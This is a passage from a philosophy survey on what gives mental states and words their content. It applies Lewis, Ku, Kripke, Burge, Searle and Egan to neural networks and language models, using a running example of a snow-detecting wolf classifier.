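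The best-known counterexample to interpretivism based on behaviour is in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines programmers listing every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one, and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Its answers are always sensible, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, because one of the programmers thought of any clever pun it makes.

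Nobody could build this machine, which philosophers call *Blockhead*. Block supposed, fairly arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation has room for 100 of them. This gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that a definition of intelligence has to give the right answer about machines that are merely conceivable. (The same arithmetic shows that a language model cannot work like Blockhead. A trillion weights of 16 bits each store only 1.6 × 10¹³ bits.)

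Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, extend the example to a whole life. A chip lists what a man called Jones would do after every sequence of stimuli that could reach his body in 150 years, and it controls a body that looks like his. They also explain why Blockhead does not think. Jones's thoughts on Tuesday depend on his thoughts on Monday, whereas Blockhead's responses for Tuesday are already on the chip on Monday, and Monday's events affect only which entry it looks up.

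Blockhead would behave exactly as Jones would in any situation. Davidson and Dennett therefore seem forced to say that it has all of Jones's beliefs, which is a strong reason to reject a purely behavioural version of the view. Lewis's view has an advantage because his data include what happens inside the machine, but none of his six principles concerns internal processing. They connect attitudes only with one another, with evidence, and with speech and other behaviour, all of which Blockhead could match.

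Elliott (2023) argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that readers have relied too heavily on the 1974 paper, and reconstructs Lewis's theory from his other writings. On this reading, a system of beliefs and desires has to be an internal state with the right causal role, which includes changing in roughly rational ways as evidence arrives. This requirement answers the objection, because Blockhead has no such state, but it also brings interpretivism closer to the theories of internal role in the previous section.

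### Does content depend on an interpreter?

Interpreting Karl is a mental activity. If Karl's beliefs have content only because someone interprets him, we still need to explain what gives the interpreter's thoughts their content, and a second interpreter's thoughts would need the same explanation. The same circularity made Grice's theory of speech unsuitable as an account of all meaning.

Lewis answers that nobody has to do any interpreting. He imagines someone who knows all the physical facts and works out Karl's beliefs, but only to dramatise a question about how some facts determine others. An assignment of contents can fit the principles best even if nobody has ever considered it, just as one route between two towns can be the shortest before anyone has measured it. Elliott compares contents with the numbers on a temperature scale. We assign numbers that mirror relations between temperatures,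 such as "hotter than", so that we can reason about heat. In the same way, we assign contents to mental states to keep track of their causes and effects. Elliott even counts it as a myth that Lewis was an interpretivist.

This reply removes the regress. The comparison with temperature is less satisfying, because Karl's belief about the wolf can be wrong, unlike a temperature. A follower of Lewis could say that we call the belief false because the content we assign to it does not fit the facts, and that assigning that content is worthwhile because it explains why Karl barred his door needlessly.

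The principle of charity also refers to *our* beliefs and values. Lewis admitted this, and asked whether it would be better to go by opinions we do not hold. But our beliefs have contents too, so a reductive theory cannot take those contents for granted. The theorist could instead specify a method for learning from evidence and require that Karl roughly follow it, without mentioning anyone who uses it. June Ku's theory, described below, tries to be this precise.

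### Chalmers's computational version

We could never know all the physical facts about Karl, but engineers can know almost all the computational facts about a neural network, including its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Chalmers uses this to pose a new version of Lewis's problem, which is to work out a system's propositional attitudes from its algorithm, its computational states and the relevant facts about its environment.

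Chalmers argues that finding individual concepts is not enough to interpret an AI system. A system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding the proposition is not enough either, because a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have one as its goal. To avoid the question of whether machines have minds, Chalmers proposes a broader notion of attitude, under which a thermostat can represent that it is 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal.

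A solution would in principle let us log a system's thoughts, but Chalmers acknowledges that nobody has a complete theory of which computational facts determine which attitudes. So far the proposal provides plenty of data but no agreed constraints on interpretation.

A system's behaviour may also have too little pattern to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a language model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation. If a chatbot argues for one aim in the morning and the opposite aim in the afternoon, with no new evidence or other reason to change, it may have no goal. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive evidence of real plans.

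### Ku's formal theory

June Ku has written a version of the theory as computer code, in a project called MetaEthical.AI. The larger aim, set out in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, is to define a goal for an AI in terms of what people value, which requires a way to read beliefs and values off a brain. Ku assumes that the computer has unlimited power and already holds a full causal model of the world, detailed enough to include the workings of every adult's brain. The account of content then has four steps:

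1. **Model the brain.** As *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* explains, the model is causal in Judea Pearl's sense. It specifies how each variable depends on others, and so what would happen if something changed them.
2. **Find the decision algorithms that the brain could be running.** A decision algorithm has degrees of belief, preferences, and rules for updating them and acting on them. It must be isomorphic to the brain's causal processes, so that its steps correspond to the brain's.
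3. **Choose the best one.** The right algorithm gives the most compressed description of the brain's behaviour while also being as charitable as possible, which means that it makes the person coherent and good at choosing means to their ends.
4. **Assign content.** Some of the algorithm's states are sense data, and each of these refers to its own occurrence. Other states get their content from logical and causal combinations of sense data.

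Roughly, the second step uses a function h that maps each brain state to a state of the algorithm. If an input x takes the brain from state b to state b′, the same input must take the algorithm from h(b) to h(b′). This must hold for every possible input, including those that never occur. This requirement gives Ku a clear reason to deny that Blockhead has Jones's beliefs, because looking up an entry in a table does not have the causal structure of updating beliefs and comparing options.

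In the fourth step, Ku holds that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states. This reverses the usual approach to the problem of distance, which assumes that a thought is about a wolf and then explains why it is not about the retinal image. On Ku's view, a system refers to external things only if it reasons in such a way that "the cause of this and that sensory state" explains its behaviour better than "this sensory state" does. For example, someone who hears a howl, looks for the animal, and expects both the sight and the sound to stop when it leaves is treating the two sensations as effects of one thing.

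This idea is promising because the image on the retina did not cause the howl, so it cannot be a common cause of both sensations. However, the wolf's mother is also a cause of both, so Ku needs to say which common cause counts, and the obvious answer is the nearest one.

Ku's assumptions prevent anyone from using the theory as it stands. Perfect compression requires knowing the length of the shortest program that reproduces the data, called its Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general. Ku suggests a finite approximation. But the shortest length also depends somewhat on the programming language, so the choice of language could decide between two interpretations that are nearly equally good. When Ku introduced the code, about 42% of its procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones, because the full program requires an infinitely powerful computer. The code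 is valuable mainly because writing it required making the theory precise. It provides no evidence yet that the method would find the right contents in a real brain.

### How to interpret the snow unit

There are two main ways to interpret U in the original snow classifier. U could represent snow, which the classifier treats as evidence of a wolf, in which case U is never wrong. Or it could represent wolves but detect them badly, in which case it is wrong about 100 photographs.

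A simple principle of charity therefore favours "snow". Lewis's improved principle is less decisive, because anyone who could see only whether a photograph contained snow would make the same 100 mistakes about wolves. The "snow" interpretation also needs an extra belief, that snow indicates wolves, which no unit in the network represents. If we apply Chalmers's distinction between active and standing attitudes, U's activation could be a current judgement that there is snow, and the weight connecting U to the label could hold the standing belief that snow indicates wolves.

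Dennett's test gives a clearer answer. Suppose we know what each photograph shows and want to record when U was active. A plain list takes 1,000 bits, one for each photograph. If we predict U's activity from the presence of a wolf and then correct the 100 exceptions, we need about 470 bits (1,000 × 0.47). Predicting it from snow leaves no exceptions to record. Both patterns are real by Dennett's standard, but the snow pattern compresses the record much further.

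On Ku's account, U probably represents neither. The classifier does not reason about what causes its inputs, so it does not refer to anything outside itself, and U would represent only the pattern of pixels.

"Snow, treated as evidence of wolf" is the better of the two main interpretations, but an interpretivist has little reason to insist on it. We can describe the network completely by saying that snow activates U and that U produces the label "wolf". Adding beliefs and desires would make this description longer. They are useful for describing a person because the description would be unmanageably long without them.

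## Theories that ground reference in a community of speakers

Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He believed much the same things about both, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he shared it with other people, some of whom could tell the trees apart. *Semantic externalism* is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as how other people use the word and which things they have used it for.

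### What a speaker need not know

Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) argues against an older view, associated with Frege and Russell, that a name refers to whoever fits the description the speaker connects with it. Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that an unknown man called Schmidt did the work and that Gödel stole it. On the older view, these people would then be referring to Schmidt when they say "Gödel", and their claim that Gödel proved incompleteness would be true. But they would be saying something false about Gödel.

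In Kripke's alternative, someone first names a thing by pointing to it or describing it, and the name then passes along a chain of speakers. Someone who overhears people talking about the physicist Richard Feynman can later refer to him without remembering the conversation or knowing how he differs from other physicists. Kripke added that people who learn a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives that name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain.

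Putnam extended this idea to natural kinds with Twin Earth, an imagined planet where a liquid called XYZ takes the place of water. He set the case in 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry. He also described a *division of linguistic labour*. Most people who buy gold rings cannot test for gold, so they rely on people who can.

Tyler Burge's "Individualism and the Mental" (1979) presents a thought experiment in which only other people's use of a word changes. A patient who has had arthritis for years tells a doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts the correction. He had a false belief about arthritis. Burge then imagines a community where "arthritis" also covers such pains in the thigh, while the patient's body and personal history stay the same. There the patient would have a different belief,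 which could be true.

| Case | What stays the same | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | what speakers believe about "Gödel" | who proved the theorem | the name still refers to Gödel |
| Twin Earth | the speaker's experiences and inferences | the liquid in the lakes | "water" refers to a different liquid |
| Arthritis | the patient's body and personal history | how other people use "arthritis" | the patient has a different belief |

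Burge's conclusion is the most controversial, because it concerns the patient's thoughts as well as his words. A critic could say that the patient has his own concept, which includes ailments of the thigh, and is wrong only about what the English word "arthritis" means. But the patient thinks the doctor has corrected him about his illness, which favours Burge.

None of these theories is fully reductive. Kripke's chains explain how reference spreads through a community, but, like Grice's theory of speech, they rely on intentions, which already have content.

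### Whether models inherit reference from human texts

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied externalism to language models in "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024). They imagine that Luke reads an article consisting of one sentence, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats it. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, even though he has never met Peano and his only belief about him is wrong. Luke's word "Peano" refers to the mathematician because it traces back to him through other people's uses of the name.

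A language model also gets its words from people. In their octopus argument, Bender and Koller assume that a model receives only the forms of words. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the words in its training texts have histories that connect them to things. If such a history is enough for Luke to refer, it may be enough for a model. This account, unlike Coelho Mollo and Millière's, does not require training to have selected states that track the world.

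Kripke's condition about intentions is one reason Mandelkern and Linzen say only that models' words *may* refer. They argue that the required intention must be minimal, something like intending to take part in the community's language, because many speakers could not describe a more specific one. They offer no clear argument that a model can have such an intention, but they also see no clear argument that it can't.

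Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history does not explain its reference even for people. The history of "water" on Earth explains why it refers to H₂O and not XYZ, because only H₂O appears in that history. But it does not explain why the word refers to H₂O and not oxygen, because people have encountered oxygen whenever they have encountered water. Appealing to chemists does not help much, because they too ask for a glass of tap water, and the purity they need varies between experiments.

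This is a good objection to the claim that history alone fixes reference, but it does not show that a model itself must have whatever else is required. Perhaps earlier speakers' intentions settled that "water" named the liquid and not one of its elements, and later speakers inherit that reference. The dispute is then whether each new user needs an intention to inherit it. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models had such intentions, or if inheriting a word did not require them.

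*Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (Koch 2025) argues that inheriting a word does not require intentions, and assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states at all. People who say "Obama" do not usually form an intention to use the name as others do. Once they have learned it, they only need to avoid intending a new use. When they first learn it, though, something has to ensure that they continue the existing practice. In people this is an intention. Koch argues that in a model it is the design, because engineers build models to use words as the training texts use them. Kripke required the intention in order to exclude cases like someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, and a model cannot privately decide to do that. If a user tells a chatbot that an aardvark is called Napoleon, the user has started the new chain and the chatbot continues it. Koch's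 conclusion is about the names in the text and leaves open whether the model itself refers to anyone.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, considers this argument needlessly controversial, since models learn words differently from people and cannot do everything people do with them. For example, a text-only model cannot look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that the claim concerns what engineers build models to do, not how the models do it, and that people can use names for things they could never recognise. This reply works, but it makes the account rely on the engineers' purposes, which already have content.

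Green's own proposal uses J. L. Austin's notion of a *phatic act*, which Green takes to be an utterance sensitive to the grammar of the words. Someone can repeat the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. The first word still refers to dogs, but it would not if dust had settled in the shape of the letters. Green concludes that models' words have their ordinary meanings because models are sensitive to grammar. Koch objects that Austin also required speakers to utter the words as part of a particular language, so a fluent English speaker whose cough sounds like "go" has not said "go".

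### Removing the human features from externalism

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, begin with the example of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, with ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections, but the diagram does not answer her question. The bank also explains that programmers trained the network on millions of old cases, adjusting it so that its outputs came closer to the scores human assessors had given. With different training data, the same program could have learned to predict people's favourite films.

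Cappelen and Dever think that externalism is the right kind of theory for AI systems, but that existing versions include features specific to humans. They propose removing these features before applying the theories to machines. Gareth Evans, for example, held that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. This explains how "Madagascar", once a name for part of the African mainland, came to refer to the island that most of the information is now about. Evans thought this information consisted of something like beliefs. Cappelen and Dever drop that requirement, so a system can refer to whatever was the dominant source of a body of information it received in training.

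It is hard to decide which features to remove. Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing the theory that would let interpreters gain the most knowledge from a system's outputs. This is sensible for a bank, but it makes the theory depend on people who already have knowledge and interests. Their criterion may also fail to settle Lucie's case. If the assessors distrusted anyone who liked French films, her score of 550 could mean that she is a poor risk or that such assessors would consider her one. Both her finances and the assessors' opinions helped to produce the training data, and it is unclear which was the dominant source.

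### Whether literal meaning requires intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the outputs of language models have no literal meaning. They argue from two premises:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if it comes from certain intentions.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have those intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else recognizes the cricket bat and assumes she means that. Most people would still judge that she has said something false. So what "bat" means here depends on her intention, not on the most sensible interpretation available to her listeners. They extend this to all words, because a speaker's intention also determines which language she is speaking. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear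 in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English.

These intentions need not be conscious, as long as a thought about the animal, and not one about sports equipment, leads Sita to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even this. A model receives text as numbered tokens, which often do not match meaningful units, and "bat" has the same number whichever kind of bat the writer meant. Training rewards predicting tokens, and the same kind of network could process amino-acid sequences or the brain activity of a fish with no way to tell the difference. The program also chooses tokens partly at random, so a model can give contradictory answers to the same question.

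The case of Sita is convincing, but it shows only that her intention selects between two meanings that English speakers have already given to "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye also describe a case where she overhears someone say that a bat was stuck in the window and reports the remark without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant. What she reports then depends on the other speaker's intention. They consider such cases rare and, following Kripke, hold that deferring to another speaker itself requires an intention. If Koch is right that design can replace that intention, such cases could be normal for models. But the comparison is imperfect because Sita defers to one speaker, while a model learns "bat" from many writers who used it in both senses. Something in the context therefore has to determine which sense applies.

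Their second premise seems weaker. The token's number is only where the processing starts. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer changes the activations for a token in response to the surrounding text. The later activations for "bat" can therefore differ between a passage about caves and one about cricket. If one of these states leads to the output, this resembles the link between thought and speech that Hattiangadi and Schoubye count as an intention. They could reply that we can interpret the activations in many other ways. But the same is true of patterns of neural firing, so they would need to explain why brains are different.

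Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers give a model's output an *ersatz* meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. A reader could do the same if an ant accidentally traced a sentence about bats in the sand. This pretense explains why outputs seem meaningful. The comparison with the ant is misleading, though, because the ant's sentence would be true only by luck, whereas a model's answers about bats depend on what people have written about bats.

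### Names for new things

A chain of earlier uses cannot explain what a new name refers to. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss this problem for *bibliotechnism*, the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries or printing presses, and not agents. A photocopy has meaning because the original does. Models also produce new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that these can still get their meaning from the training text. They start with n-gram models, which choose each word by how often it followed the previous few words. Even a new sentence from such a model consists of words copied from meaningful text.

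New names are harder to explain this way. Suppose a user gives a chatbot some field notes about a wolf pack, and the chatbot names the limping wolf "Brindle". No training text used that name for that wolf. Lederman and Mahowald argue that bibliotechnism has to become very complicated to handle such cases, and that we can explain them more simply by supposing that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They conclude that this is evidence that models have these attitudes, at least for anyone who gives some credence to interpretivism.

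The program's use of "Brindle" for the wolf is probably not strong evidence against bibliotechnism. A defender of the view can say that the field notes identify the wolf and that the user completes the naming by accepting the name. This reply is less convincing if the program uses the name only in its own later processing and nobody ever reads it.

Another possibility is that a language model's words get their reference from its designers' intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* (Wheeler 2025) describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an e-mail account. Their bank sends each of them automatic messages addressed to "Samuel". Every message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank is thinking of either, because the bank and its customers share a system for sending such messages. Similarly, a thermostat can display the true temperature without intending to. On Wheeler's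 view, a language model's sentences can be true or false because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers.

Wheeler rejects Koch's appeal to chains, arguing that training uses texts only as data about which words are likely to follow which. In the same way, someone could count how often "and" appears in philosophy books without caring what the philosophers meant. Wheeler's evidence includes ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak support because a chatbot can produce such an account from published descriptions without access to its own processing.

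Wheeler's example also seems to need a chain. The bank's purposes explain why its messages are addressed to customers, but the "Samuel" in one message refers to the father because he filled in a form. A model's training texts and the user's prompt could do what the form does. If so, the designers' intentions add to Koch's explanation more than they replace it. Those intentions also help explain "Brindle", since the designers wanted the chatbot to be able to name things, and the notes determine which wolf it has named.

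### Why a word's reference does not settle what activations represent

The word "wolf" in a model's output may refer to wolves even if none of the model's activations do. Similarly, someone who repeats the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" may use a word for dogs without thinking about dogs. People give words their meanings by using them with one another, but nobody uses a network's intermediate activations to communicate. Cappelen and Dever have Lucie point to a unit whose first output is 13,483 and ask what that number represents about her. The bank can explain her score of 550 by the assessors' practice of giving scores, but that practice never included the unit's outputs.

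Burge's arthritis case is a reason not to separate words and internal states completely. If a model has a state that works like a belief about arthritis, doctors' use of the word "arthritis" may help determine the state's content. But this applies only to states closely connected with a public word, and a network may have many states that no word expresses. Søgaard suggests that communication chains fix the reference of proper names, while a model's internal organisation fixes concepts such as colour.

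When the community fixes what a word or label means, we cannot discover that meaning by examining the network alone. If the training texts had come from speakers of English*, whose words look like ours but mean different things, the model would plausibly have had the same weights. But on the inheritance view its words would refer to different things, so an interpreter also needs to know where the texts came from. We usually do know this. A label such as "high risk" is harder to interpret, because its meaning may depend on standards that only the original assessors knew.

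The snow classifier's engineers took the label "wolf" from English, so its meaning depends on how English speakers use the word, and those speakers defer to zoologists. Suppose zoologists discover that 20 of the 50 animals labelled as dogs and photographed in snow are wolves. The classifier then makes 80 mistakes instead of 100, although nothing inside it has changed. The discovery does not help us choose between "snow" and "wolf" as the content of U, because nobody uses U to say anything. An engineer might call U "the snow unit", but that would only name it.

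## Views that meaning cannot or need not be reduced

The theories described so far disagree about which physical facts give a state its content, but they all assume that some do. Some philosophers reject this assumption because they think that meaning involves norms or consciousness and that physical facts could not supply either. Others think a science of the mind does not need a theory of content, or should stop talking about content altogether.

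### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) sets out an argument that Kripke found in Wittgenstein's later work. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57, and now works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, *quus*:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

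If so, the answer that fits her earlier meaning is 5. All her past answers fit both functions. The sceptic grants her perfect memory and access to every fact about her mind and behaviour, then asks which fact makes it true that she meant plus. She might say that she learned a general rule, such as counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three objections to the reply that she meant plus because she was disposed to answer 125. First, her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to read in a lifetime, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Second, people make systematic errors, and someone who always forgets to carry a digit is adding badly, but on this theory would be correctly computing some other function.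 Third, what she means by "plus" seems to determine what she *should* answer, while a disposition determines only what she will answer.

How much a reductive theory must explain depends on whether "should" here implies an obligation or only a standard of correctness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), nearly everyone accepts that meaning separates correct from incorrect uses of a word, but many philosophers, including Fodor and Hattiangadi, deny that it creates obligations. Their view seems right. Someone who calls a dog a wolf to frighten a child has said something false, but has not broken a duty that comes from the word "wolf". If so, a reductive theory needs to explain only correctness, which it already had to explain to account for misrepresentation.

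Answering the sceptic might seem easier for a machine, because we can inspect how it works. A circuit that adds eight-bit numbers produces the same output state for 57 + 1 and 30 + 28. Plus gives 58 for both, but quus gives 5 for the first and 58 for the second, so no consistent reading of the outputs makes the circuit compute quus.

A circuit with an eight-bit output can represent only the numbers from 0 to 255. Given 200 + 100, it loses the highest bit and outputs 300 − 256 = 44. It may be adding and making a mistake, or it may be correctly computing addition modulo 256, in which the count returns to zero after 255. Engineers use both operations, and the wiring is the same. Kripke made a similar point about breakdowns. If a wire melts and the outputs change, we call this a malfunction because the designer wanted something else, but a designer's wants already have content, so appealing to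 them assumes what a reduction has to explain.

The best reductive reply is that history can set a standard of correctness without a designer. Millikan argued in 1990 that a male hoverfly follows a rule when it turns to intercept a female, although many other rules fit every turn its ancestors made. Selection preserved the mechanism because turns of a certain kind lead to interception, so a fly that turns differently has made an error. Likewise, if a circuit has persisted because it added up bills correctly, then its answer of 44 is a mistake.

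History alone does not exclude functions that differ from plus only for sums that nobody has ever needed. To exclude them, a reductionist can appeal to Lewis's idea that the correct interpretation favours natural properties, and argue that addition is more natural than its rivals. Kripke objected that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about a fact, whereas the sceptic denies that there is a fact. But on Lewis's view, naturalness helps make an interpretation correct and is not just evidence for it. So inspecting the mechanism answers part of the challenge, and a reductionist who accepts both proper functions and naturalness has a reasonable answer to the rest.

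Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". He proposed, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that we can properly say someone means addition by "plus" when her answers agree with the community's, even though no fact about her makes this true. Other philosophers hold that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state that nothing else explains.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies Kripke's sceptical argument to language models. It argues that a theory of meaning as use can explain why a model behaves correctly on inputs like its training data, but cannot show that a word keeps its meaning on very different inputs. This is a fair warning against inferring too much from familiar test questions. But we can test whether a model will answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, and the result would not satisfy Kripke's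 sceptic.

### Whether meaning requires consciousness or a brain

John Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) imagines an English speaker who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the rules specify, and passes them back. The answers convince the people outside that they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but the person in the room understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer following the same rules would also only be manipulating shapes, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

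Critics replied that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and would then be the whole system but still not understand Chinese. He also distinguished the intrinsic intentionality of thoughts from the derived intentionality of public signs such as ink marks. In his view, a computer's symbols have only derived intentionality, while brains produce intrinsic intentionality through their biological powers.

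Most reductive theories are compatible with Searle's conclusion about programs. Dretske required a lawful connection between a state and what it indicates, and Millikan required a history of selection, and following a rulebook guarantees neither. Searle considered putting the room inside a robot with cameras, and replied that the cameras would only send the person more meaningless shapes. But a causal theory of the robot's states does not predict that the person inside would understand them, any more than it predicts that a single neuron understands English. The example is a stronger objection to theories on which a state's internal role is enough for meaning. Searle also never explained how biology makes a state about one thing rather than another.

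Terence Horgan, John Tienson and Uriah Kriegel, among others, argue that the basic kind of aboutness comes from conscious experience, a view they call *phenomenal intentionality*. A brain in a vat that has always received the same signals as an ordinary person's brain could have the experience of seeing a wolf on a hillside. It would seem to be wrong about its surroundings, so its experience must have a content, even though no wolf or hillside has ever affected it. The view may also remove indeterminacy. Someone who thinks of a rabbit seems to know at once that the thought is not about undetached rabbit parts, even though the external facts fit both.

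Most of what brains do is unconscious, so the view must also explain unconscious states. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), discusses a proposal by Horgan and George Graham that conscious states have fixed contents, which act as "anchor points". A person's other states then have whatever contents make the whole set most rational. Egan doubts that the anchors would be enough to settle what the other states represent, and points out that scientists do not use them. Charles Gallistel, for example, attributed to the Tunisian desert ant a representation of its own position because of how it forages and the mistakes it makes, without considering what being an ant feels like. This is weaker evidence than Egan suggests, since researchers might find out what a state represents without knowing what ultimately gives it content.

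The plus and quus argument raises a harder problem. Kripke considered the reply that meaning plus by "+" is a distinctive experience, and argued that no one could work out from such a feeling how to answer 68 + 57. Even if thinking of addition feels different from thinking of quaddition, we still need to know how the feeling determines the answers to sums the thinker has never considered. A defender can say that some experiences simply have such contents, but this leaves those contents unexplained. If the view is right, a network without consciousness has no content of its own. Goldstein and Levinstein set such theories aside because it is hard to say whether an AI system could have the experiences these theories require.

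### Do the leading theories presuppose representation?

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) asks how a physical system first comes to have representations, meaning states that are directed at something, that the rest of the system uses in ways that depend on their content, and that can be wrong by the system's own standards. Wu argues that the leading theories presuppose such states. The language of thought theory, for example, starts with symbols that already have meanings. Wu compares this to explaining the first replicating molecule by appealing to genetic replication.

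Wu accepts that neither natural selection nor proper function presupposes representation, but holds that teleosemantics does presuppose it, in the idea that other parts of the organism already use a state to guide behaviour.

This does not seem right, because a state can guide behaviour before it represents anything. Imagine bacteria containing a molecule that changes shape in acid. By chance, a mutation makes the changed molecule reverse the motor that drives the cell, so the mutants turn back from acid and leave more descendants. After many generations, the link persists because it kept cells out of acid. On Millikan's theory, the changed shape now means that there is acid here, and it misrepresents when some harmless chemical produces it. But when the mutation first occurred, the changed shape already reversed the motor without representing anything.

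Wu anticipates a similar reply and answers that a physical description does not explain why the state counts as a representation. But teleosemantics claims to explain this, since it holds that to represent is to have such a history and such effects. Swampman may be a reason to think this claim is false, but it does not show that the claim is circular. If "sensitive to content" means something more than having these effects and this history, Wu's definition rules out teleosemantics from the start.

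Wu's third requirement, that a system can be wrong by its own standards, is harder for the bacterium to meet because nothing in the cell registers a mistake. A bird that learns from a foul-tasting butterfly comes closer to meeting it, since the bird's own reaction corrects it. Teleosemanticists have said less about how such systems arise than about what their states mean, and Wu is right to ask for more. Wu also uses language models to illustrate performance without clear signs of representation, but the evidence comes largely from studies published in 2023 and 2024, so we can infer little from it about current models.

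### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan argues that a science of the mind does not have to say what makes a state about one thing rather than another. For example, in Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's theory of how people reach for an object such as a cup, the brain works out the hand's position from the joint angles, locates the cup, and subtracts the hand's position from the cup's. If the hand is at (10, 20) and the cup at (40, 60), measured in centimetres, the difference is (30, 40), so the hand has to move 50 centimetres. The brain then converts this difference into changes in the joint angles.

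Egan points out that a sailor could use the same subtraction to plot a course to buried treasure. The states of the mechanism therefore have what Egan calls *mathematical content*, which means that they stand for the numbers or vectors that are the function's inputs and outputs. The full theory also describes the algorithm, the neurons that carry it out, and relevant facts about the environment, such as which states normally vary with the positions of cups. Together, these explain how people grasp things. When scientists add that a state represents the cup's location, they give it a *cognitive content*. On Egan's view this is a gloss, which connects the mathematics to the ability the scientists wanted to explain.

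Egan's main argument is that the facts leave several glosses open. Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, which summarises a 2025 book, argues that a theorist can say the frog's state means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". The choice depends on whether the theorist wants to explain the frog's place in its ecosystem, its survival or its mechanism for catching prey. Egan's *Content is pragmatic* makes the same criticism of Shea's theory, arguing that it gives determinate contents only with the help of such interests. Error is also relative to a task. If an early visual state responds to a shadow as it would to an edge, the mechanism is doing its usual calculation correctly, and we call the result a misrepresentation because the animal needed to find edges.

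Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, replies that uncertainty about exactly what a toad's neurons represent does not show that they represent nothing. How the mechanism works and where the animal lives rule out most candidate contents, regardless of what anyone wants to explain. Orlandi also asks why attributing to someone the belief that it is raining picks out the state that makes them take an umbrella. A realist can answer that the state represents rain. Egan could answer that rain regularly causes the state, but that would be a step towards a causal theory of its content.

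Another dispute is whether the gloss comes after the science. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that neuroscientists cannot decide which patterns of activity count as vehicles without first assigning contents. Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, warns that if cognitive content helps identify which computation a system performs, the computation is partly a gloss too. In *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan says that content is a gloss because theorists' interests help determine it. This explains why Egan calls content a gloss, but it does not answer the worry that the same interests help determine which vehicles and computations theorists find.

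The snow unit is a good case for Egan's view. The causes and effects of U, together with its training, explain every label the classifier gives, right or wrong. An engineer who wants to predict the response to new photographs will find it useful to say that U means "snow". Another who wants to explain why training kept the connection might say that U means "wolf" and is sometimes wrong. Both would expect the same behavior from the network, and they can agree about its whole history. Once we know U's causes, effects and history, there seems to be nothing further about U to dispute.

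This account is harder to extend to people. A theorist who chooses a gloss has purposes, and a purpose has content. If that content is also only a gloss, it depends on someone's purposes in turn. Egan could reply that the theory describes what scientists do when they attribute content, without trying to say what content is. That reply is reasonable, but it leaves the original question about human thought unanswered.

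### Dropping talk of content

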